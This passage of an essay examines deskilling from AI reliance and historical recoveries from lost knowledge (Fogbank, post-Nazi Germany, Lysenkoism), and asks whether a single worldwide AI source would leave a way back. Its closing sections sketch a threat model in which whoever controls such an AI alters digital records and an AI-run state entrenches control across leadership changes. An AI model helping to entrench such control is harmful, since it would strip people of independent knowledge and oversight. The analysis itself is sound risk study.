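| Examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
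| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from before AI to after it. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%.

None of these studies shows a skill disappearing and then returning. Sánchez concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. A doctor who has performed 2,000 colonoscopies would probably regain a lost habit with practice, but a skill that a whole generation never learned is harder to replace.

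The United States had this problem with Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When the government wanted to make it again in the 2000s, it found that it had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers built a new plant, followed the records they had, and got a material that didn't work properly. The original had depended on an impurity that its makers hadn't known was important. The engineers solved the problem after some years of delay, with plenty of money and with old samples to study.

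How long a larger recovery takes depends on how many experts remain. If each expert can train two beginners every ten years and none retire, the number of experts triples each decade. A country that has kept 1% of its experts could then replace the rest in about 42 years. One that has kept 0.01% would need about 84 years, only twice as long with a hundredth as many experts. A country with none left would have to learn from foreigners or from records, or make the discoveries again.

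### How societies recovered from controlled information

In Germany, institutions recovered from Nazi rule faster than beliefs did. Between 1933 and 1945, schools, youth groups and the media taught young Germans to hate Jews. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied surveys from 1996 and 2006, decades after West Germany became a democracy in 1949. They found that people who had grown up under the Nazis were still much more antisemitic than those born earlier or later. The share of this group who gave extreme answers to a whole series of questions was two to three times as high as in the overall population. The effect was greatest in places where antisemitic parties had been popular before 1914.

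So indoctrination can last a lifetime, but these Germans didn't pass on all of their beliefs to their children, and the country could build a democracy while many of them were still alive. Most adults in 1945 had also gone to school before Hitler took power. If the regime had lasted seventy years, hardly anyone would have remembered life before it.

Soviet genetics recovered from a different sort of control. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with Stalin's support, rejected the existence of genes. In 1948 the government banned the teaching of genetics, and many biologists lost their jobs. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, had already died in prison. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1965, shortly after Nikita Khrushchev, his later protector, lost office. Soviet biologists could then learn from foreign journals, which had reported the structure of DNA, and from colleagues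 who had quietly kept working, some of them in physics institutes. But Soviet genetics remained behind for many years.

Both recoveries needed outside sources, surviving records, people who remembered, and an end to the control. A worldwide AI source would weaken all four.

| What recovery needed | Germany after 1945 | Soviet genetics after 1964 | If one AI source served the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
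| Outside sources | Foreign broadcasts, exiles, occupying powers | Foreign laboratories and journals | No foreign country with better information, though nature can still contradict the AI |
| Surviving records | Older books and the regime's own files | Older textbooks, Vavilov's seed collection | Paper and offline copies, if anyone can still use them |
| People who remembered | Adults schooled before 1933 | Geneticists who had kept working | Fewer each decade |
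| An end to the control | Military defeat | Khrushchev's fall and Lysenko's dismissal | Only pressure from within |

### Whether a worldwide source would leave a way back

Nature is the most dependable of these, because no one can switch it off. If every AI assistant wrongly said that people without a fever can't spread an infection, those people would still infect others. An unintentional error about the physical world therefore keeps producing evidence that it is wrong, which people can notice as long as someone is looking. This makes a permanent mistake about medicine or engineering unlikely, though a temporary one could kill millions.

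False beliefs about history, or about whether a government deserves obedience, are less likely to be corrected this way. A false belief that the rulers won an election, for example, wouldn't make crops fail. These are also the beliefs a controller would most want to protect. Records could contradict them, but someone who controlled the world's main source of information could alter the digital copies and tell people the paper ones were forgeries.

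Human controllers die, though, and quarrel over who comes next. Stalin's death and Khrushchev's fall did more to free Soviet biology than any argument about genes. Control could last for centuries only if the system survived every change of leader. That would probably require the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear, which AI could run without people.

The control would also have to be complete. One country that kept its own hospitals, archives and universities could do for the rest of the world what foreign laboratories did for Soviet biologists. If each of 200 countries independently had only a 5% chance of keeping them, the chance that none did would be about one in 29,000. The real chance would be higher, because the same cheap and excellent assistant would give every country a reason to let its own institutions decline.
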